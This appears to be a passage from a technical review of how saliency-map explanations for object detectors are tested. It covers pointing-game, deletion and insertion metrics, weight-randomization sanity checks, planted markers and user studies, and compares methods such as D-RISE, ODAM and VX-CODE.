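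Even with the match score, Shapley values can give credit to an input that the researchers would call irrelevant. Suppose the score is 1 whenever the pedestrian's body is visible, 0.6 when only the shadow is visible, and 0 when both are hidden. The body then gets 0.7 and the shadow 0.3. By the logical definition, the shadow is irrelevant because the score is 1 with or without it when the body is visible. A developer might still want to know that the detector can partly fall back on the shadow. The two sides disagree about what "important" should mean, and neither has made a mathematical mistake.

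The researchers propose a value function that is 1 if the visible inputs guarantee essentially the same output, and 0 otherwise. For a detector, the user would have to define "the same", for example as a match score of at least 0.6. Each redundant patch then reaches the threshold alone, while the complementary patches reach it only together, but all four get a Shapley value of 0.5. Shapley values based on the new function therefore still don't distinguish redundant patches from complementary ones, and they also discard the size of each effect.

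One defence of SHAP is that researchers have used it widely and successfully, including in leading scientific journals. The paper answers that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". Others suggest having subject experts check the results, which the paper considers error-prone for complex models. These defences concern SHAP's usefulness and do not refute the counterexamples.

The paper's experiments do not include detectors, and their only images are 20 handwritten digits. On these digits, SHAP and the new scores shared almost none of their five highest-ranked pixels. Neighbouring pixels in these images are often interchangeable, so two sensible methods could easily pick different ones. The criticism is therefore a reason to examine the value function used for image detectors, but it does not show how often their Shapley maps mislead.

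## How the explanations are tested

Nobody knows which pixels a detector relied on in an ordinary photograph, so researchers test saliency maps indirectly. Some compare the map with the object's outline, or change the pixels it ranks highest and measure how the output changes. Others randomize the network's weights, add an artificial cue to the training images, or ask people to judge the map. These tests measure different properties, and the same method can rank first in one and last in another.

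### Comparing the map with the object

The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest point of a map lies inside the object's true box. A stricter version uses the true outline instead. The energy-based version measures the share of the map's total heat that lies inside the box or outline. Zhao and Chan also measured overlap by keeping only the pixels above a threshold and computing the IoU of this area with the true outline. They repeated this for different thresholds and took the area under the resulting curve.

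All three measures assume that the detector uses only the object. If it finds a sink partly by the tap above it, a correct map may peak on the tap, which counts as a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for a biased detector, whose maps should highlight the context.

A map can also score well without explaining anything. Zhao and Chan tested only detections whose IoU with the true box was above 0.9. Suppose a map has uniform heat inside the predicted box and none outside, and the box's centre is taken as the brightest point. At that IoU, the centre always lies inside the true box, as does more than 90% of the heat. Such a map would beat ODAM, which scored 91.9% in the pointing game and had 73.1% of its heat inside the box.

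The overlap score depends heavily on how the researcher summarizes the curve of IoU against threshold. ODAM's best IoU was 0.421, at a threshold of 0.1, well above D-RISE's best of 0.249, at a threshold of 0.7. D-RISE needs the higher threshold because of its constant background. But the areas under the two curves were almost equal, at 0.163 for ODAM and 0.157 for D-RISE.

### Removing and restoring pixels

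Deletion and insertion test whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. Let $x_{-q}$ be the photograph without the fraction $q$ of pixels that the map ranks highest, and let $x_{+q}$ be an empty image with only those pixels restored. For a target scalar $T$, the scores are the areas under two curves:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \int_0^1 T(x_{-q})\,dq, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \int_0^1 T(x_{+q})\,dq$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Some researchers also report the difference, Ins − Del, as an overall score. Both scores depend only on how the pixels are ranked, so increasing a map's contrast changes neither.

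The result can depend on the choice of $T$. Suppose that removing the top tenth of the pixels leaves the left pedestrian's box almost in place, with an IoU of 0.9, but lowers the confidence for "person" from 0.9 to 0.3. No other class becomes more probable, so the cosine similarity of the class probabilities stays near 1.

| Score recorded | Value after removal |
|---|---|
| Confidence, relative to the original | 0.33 |
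| IoU with the original box | 0.90 |
| Match score without objectness | 0.90 |
| IoU × relative confidence | 0.30 |

The pixels the map highlights seem important if the test records confidence, but unimportant if it records the match score. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe the product in the last row as a deletion score for detectors.

Recent work often reports position and class separately. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) and *EIVE* (2026), which explains transformer detectors, both compute insertion and deletion for confidence and for IoU. *EIVE* measures IoU against the true box rather than the original prediction, which matters when the prediction was poor. If a person's leg made the detector draw a surfboard's box too large, removing the leg may raise the IoU from 0.7 to 0.9. Deletion rewards a map when removing the regions it highlights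 lowers the score, so it would penalize a map that correctly identified the leg.

Tests on failed detections raise a similar problem. Yamauchi and colleagues took 200 detections with the wrong class and measured how quickly each map's top pixels restored the original, mistaken prediction. VX-CODE, adding patches in groups of three, scored 0.738 on this insertion test, compared with 0.627 for D-RISE and 0.413 for ODAM. *PhaseWin* instead reports how often a map can guide the detector to a correct detection. The pixels that caused a dog to be labelled "bird" may not be the ones that would get it labelled "dog", so a method could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

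*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, names three choices that affect such tests: the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether the score is for the predicted or the true class. The replacement is the hardest to settle. Painting pixels black may lower the score because black areas are unusual inputs for the network, rather than because information was removed.

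Hooker and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels from the training images and retrained the network, so that it was not tested on a kind of image it had never seen. Several attribution methods then did little better than a random ranking. Retraining would take a lot of computation for detectors, since testing three methods at five levels of removal requires fifteen training runs. It also measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for a new network, which is not quite the same as measuring what the original network used. Later researchers avoided retraining by filling the removed regions with replacements that look more like ordinary image content.

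### Two sets of results that do not combine

Petsiuk and colleagues tested every detection that YOLOv3 made on the COCO validation images. Their deletion and insertion curves recorded the match score.

| Method | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, outline | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

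D-RISE scored best on every measure, but its margins varied widely. It barely beat the plain gradient on deletion, even though the gradient's brightest point was outside the object almost half the time. The deletion scores may be close because a gradient map highlights scattered pixels to which the network is especially sensitive, and changing those can disrupt detection even if they contain little of the object.

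Zhao and Chan also used COCO, but they explained detections from FCOS, replaced deleted pixels with random values and recorded the confidence as a percentage:

| Method | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, outline | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.7% | 22.5% | 92.8 | 36.8 |
| D-RISE | 82.6% | 68.0% | 73.4 | 43.4 |
| ODAM | 91.9% | 82.6% | 72.7 | 50.3 |

ODAM's 91.9% and D-RISE's 96.6% in the other table don't show that D-RISE does better in the pointing game, because D-RISE scored only 82.6% in Zhao and Chan's test, with the same number and size of masks. Zhao and Chan selected well-fitting boxes, which should have made the game easier, so the drop of 14 percentage points probably comes from the detector or from details of the implementation. D-RISE's deletion scores differ even more, from 0.044 in one table to 73.4% in the other, about seventeen times as much,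 because the two tests record different quantities on different detectors with different procedures.

The choice of metric can also change which method ranks higher. In Yamauchi and colleagues' test on DETR, D-RISE beat ODAM in the pointing game, but ODAM did better in the energy-based version, with 31.5% of its saliency inside the box compared with 13.0% for D-RISE.

### Testing a method with its own target

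D-RISE and ODAM each won in a test that favored it by measuring the score it explains. D-RISE builds its map from match scores on masked images, and Petsiuk and colleagues tested it with match scores on images with missing pixels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps in that test explained only a class probability, but the match score also depends on the position of the box. Zhao and Chan's curves recorded the confidence score, which ODAM explained, while D-RISE still explained the match score.

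The circularity is stronger for VX-CODE, because the insertion test restores patches in the same order that the method's search chose to raise the match score. Yamauchi and colleagues also used separate VX-CODE orders for the insertion and deletion tests, while the other methods had to use one map for both. VX-CODE's overall score therefore combines the results of two explanations.

The table gives the overall scores, insertion minus deletion, for 1,000 detections in each column. PASCAL VOC is an older dataset with 20 classes.

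| Method | DETR, COCO | Faster R-CNN, COCO | DETR, VOC | Faster R-CNN, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.523 | 0.577 |
| ODAM | 0.509 | 0.706 | 0.383 | 0.705 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.757 | 0.774 | 0.647 | 0.750 |
| VX-CODE, single patches | 0.851 | 0.840 | 0.768 | 0.760 |
| VX-CODE, groups of three | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.787 |

A method that uses the same score as the test doesn't always perform best. SSGrad-CAM++ beat D-RISE in every column, although D-RISE samples the score that the test records. Even VX-CODE lost one of the eight insertion and deletion comparisons. For Faster R-CNN on VOC, its insertion score was 0.827 with single patches and 0.850 with groups of three, compared with 0.890 for SSGrad-CAM++. A search that looks only one step ahead can make poor early choices that later steps don't make up for.

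Yamauchi and colleagues defend the tests as long-established measures that allow a fair comparison, and point out that VX-CODE also scored highest in the pointing game, with 95% for insertion and 97% for deletion. This result is only partly independent support because, for all but large objects, VX-CODE searches only in and around the box, so its brightest patch is always near the object. Yamauchi and colleagues also note that the pointing game measures localization, not faithfulness.

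Insertion curves show which regions are enough to produce a detection. Suppose the first eight patches bring the match score for the left pedestrian to 0.9. Anyone can check this by giving the detector an image with only those patches, regardless of how the program found them. On COCO with DETR, VX-CODE's insertion curve was 20% above that of the next-best method when a tenth of the image was visible. This gap means that there were smaller sufficient regions than the ones the other maps had found.

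However, this applies to images that are mostly black. Other sets of patches may work equally well, and the detector may rely on different ones in the full photograph. To compare methods more fairly, a researcher could order the patches using one score and test that order with another. For example, the search could use the match score and black patches, and the test could use confidence and blurred patches. A method that led only because it had adapted to the details of its own score should then lose its lead.

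### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

A saliency map that explains a network has to depend on that network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this requirement for classifiers. In the model randomization test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new maps with the original. In the data randomization test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This second network's maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

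Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed the model test because its maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With several blocks of layers randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the pixels kept much of their ranking by absolute attribution. When the researchers included the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the image's outlines can remain visible in the map. People who look only at brightness could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

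Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied both tests to detectors. For the model test, they explained 15 detections from COCO images and judged the maps by eye on six points. A map from a scrambled detector lost a point, for example, if it looked like an edge detector's output or had a regular artefact, and gained one if its texture had changed. Any positive point earned a bonus, which makes 7 the highest possible score. Adding SmoothGrad to either method made no difference to the scores:

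| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Researchers who tested explanations by randomizing detectors' weights concluded that the detector matters more than the explanation method. The two can also interact. Guided backpropagation failed on classifiers but got the top score on EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLU layers. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at ReLUs, so without them it becomes the plain gradient, which had passed the original test. On Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern remained after the weights were randomized, both for class scores and for the edges of the box. The pattern also made the numerical measure, structural similarity, misleading, since it stayed high because one checkerboard resembles another.

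The verdicts in this study are inconsistent. According to its results section, all the methods passed the model test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passed both tests. Yet the data test used only SSD with a VGG16 backbone, trained on pictures of marine debris. The researchers trained one copy of this detector on random class labels and noisy boxes, and every method produced different maps for it. For some detections, though, the maps differed only in texture and strength. Rescaling removes differences in strength, so a user might not notice them.

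Petsiuk and colleagues also scrambled a detector's weights and found that the D-RISE maps became unintelligible, though they gave no numbers. The result is reassuring, but almost any method that uses random grid masks should pass this test. The masks don't depend on the photograph, so its content can affect the map only through the detector's scores. If those scores no longer depend sensibly on the image, the map shows only speckle. D-CLOSE could behave differently because its superpixels follow edges in the photograph, and those edges could remain visible even with random scores.

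For VX-CODE, Yamauchi and colleagues measured the change on 100 DETR detections. The rank correlation between the original and scrambled maps was about zero (−0.03 for insertion and −0.01 for deletion). The structural similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.14 for insertion and 0.31 for deletion. Some of that similarity may come from the search area, since both maps of a small object are blank far from its box.

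Passing a sanity check shows only that a map depends on the network or its training, not that the map is correct. A program that turned the network's weights into random dots would pass the model test. The results also depend on the images. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld redesigned the test with pictures that combined several objects or parts of objects, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then passed. Padmanabhan and colleagues also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who ran sanity checks on faithfulness measures and found the measures unreliable.

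### Three methods under one protocol

A common protocol removes some of the differences between papers. In 2025, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, in *ODExAI*, proposed one for detectors and demonstrated it on D-CLOSE, D-RISE and G-CAME. It includes the pointing game, the share of heat inside the box, deletion and insertion based on the predicted class probability, and running time. It also includes sparsity, the largest value in a map divided by its average after rescaling. These are the results on COCO:

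| Measure | D-CLOSE | D-RISE | G-CAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| **YOLOX** | | | |
| Insertion | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Deletion | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Pointing game | 87.9% | 86.6% | 94.3% |
| Heat inside the box | 35.5% | 18.5% | 67.2% |
| Sparsity | 25.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Seconds per map | 70 | 99 | 0.4 |
| **Faster R-CNN** | | | |
| Insertion | 0.912 | 0.867 | 0.718 |
| Deletion | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.169 |
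| Pointing game | 88.5% | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Heat inside the box | 36.1% | 20.7% | 70.1% |
| Sparsity | 26.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Seconds per map | 71 | 99 | 0.5 |

G-CAME locates the object most reliably and takes about half a second, but it has the worst insertion and deletion scores. Its Gaussian window draws the map towards the detection, which raises its pointing-game score. D-CLOSE has the best insertion and deletion scores but takes more than a minute. Results on VOC were similar, though with YOLOX the overall scores of D-CLOSE and D-RISE were nearly equal, at 0.676 and 0.672, and D-RISE did better on deletion.

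Sparsity scores need careful interpretation because increasing a map's contrast can raise them. Suppose a tenth of a map's pixels have the value 1, a tenth have the value 0 and the rest have 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the sparsity is 2. Squaring every value lowers the average to 0.3 and raises the sparsity to 3.3, without changing how the pixels rank. D-CLOSE multiplies maps together in its last step, which has much the same effect.

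G-CAME's sparsity is also hard to reconcile with its other results. A sparsity of 2.84 means that the average value of a rescaled map is about 0.35. For a single map with this average to have 67% of its heat inside the box, the box would have to cover at least 24% of the image. Most COCO objects are far smaller. Averaging over many maps could explain some of the discrepancy, but the sparsity figure is weak evidence that G-CAME's maps are diffuse.

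Nguyen and colleagues used 2,000 masks for both D-RISE and D-CLOSE, but D-RISE still took about 40% longer on YOLOX. The times match those in the original D-CLOSE paper, where D-RISE had 5,000 masks and D-CLOSE 4,000. The overall YOLOX scores, 0.88 and 0.77, also match that paper, so this part of the table may add little independent evidence. *PhaseWin* counts detector runs instead of seconds, which makes the amount of computation easier to compare across machines.

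*ODExAI* calls its comparison a toy experiment and lists its limits, including the small number of methods and the lack of a common scale. It suggests scoring each method against a baseline that deliberately violates the property under test. The evenly coloured box would be a useful baseline for the heat share. It would have scored above 90% on Zhao and Chan's detections, so no method's score would have shown that it does more than draw the box.

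### Planted markers

Planting a cue during training comes closest to a test with a known answer. Petsiuk and colleagues added dots to hydrants and stop signs, and Yamauchi and colleagues biased a detector with a square marker, so both groups knew where a faithful map should show heat. The pointing game would count heat on the square marker as an error, because the marker lay outside the box.

A planted marker gives only part of the correct explanation. A detector may learn the marker without depending on it fully, so researchers have to check its accuracy with and without the marker. Both groups did so, and their detectors still found some objects without it. A good map should therefore show the marker and parts of the object, but nobody knows how strongly it should highlight each.

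The markers do not show which method is best either. On the biased detector, D-RISE had a better (lower) deletion score than VX-CODE for all seven classes, for example 0.014 against 0.034 for aeroplanes and 0.008 against 0.034 for sofas. This is surprising, since VX-CODE's deletion version searches for the patches whose removal lowers the detector's score most. Patch size may explain the result. For an object that covers more than a fifth of the image, VX-CODE uses an 8 × 8 grid, so each patch is 1.6% of the image, and a marker on a patch boundary takes two or more steps to remove. A D-RISE map can rank the marker's own pixels first.

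Small, bright markers are also easier to find than most natural context. A method that locates a blue dot may miss the sea around a surfboard, where no single patch matters much. A stronger test would use markers of different sizes and contrasts, fix in advance what counts as finding one, and report the success rate over many images. It would also compare the detector with a second one trained on the same images without markers, using the same marked photographs for both. If the method highlights the dot for both detectors, it may only be responding to a conspicuous spot.

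### What people prefer

In user studies, people often choose which of two maps looks better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and a weaker version, YOLOv3-Tiny, had detected correctly. They showed people a D-RISE map from each detector for every object. Because both detections were correct, people had only the maps to judge by. The 32 participants gave five responses per object, and preferred the stronger detector's map in 50.2% of cases and the weaker one's in 27.4%. Zhao and Chan did a similar study with ODAM and two versions of FCOS that were closer in accuracy. Their participants favoured the better detector in 38.2% of responses and the weaker one in 28.6%.

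In these studies, a consistent preference for one network's maps suggests that the maps reflect differences between the networks, because an edge detector would produce identical maps for both and give people no reason to prefer either. But the studies assume that a more accurate object detector relies on evidence that people find more sensible. A detector could become more accurate by making better use of the background, and participants might then prefer the weaker detector's maps.

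Ranking several methods on the same detector, as Zhao and Chan's participants also did, provides even weaker evidence. Most people expect a detector to rely on the object itself, so a tidy map centred on the object has an advantage whether or not it is faithful.

Researchers could instead ask people to predict the detector's behaviour. Participants would see the left pedestrian and a saliency map, then say whether the detector would still find the person if the legs were covered. Researchers would check the answers by running the detector on the edited photograph. They would then compare the participants' accuracy with that of people who saw only the photograph and the predicted box, to find out whether the map helped participants predict the detector's behaviour.
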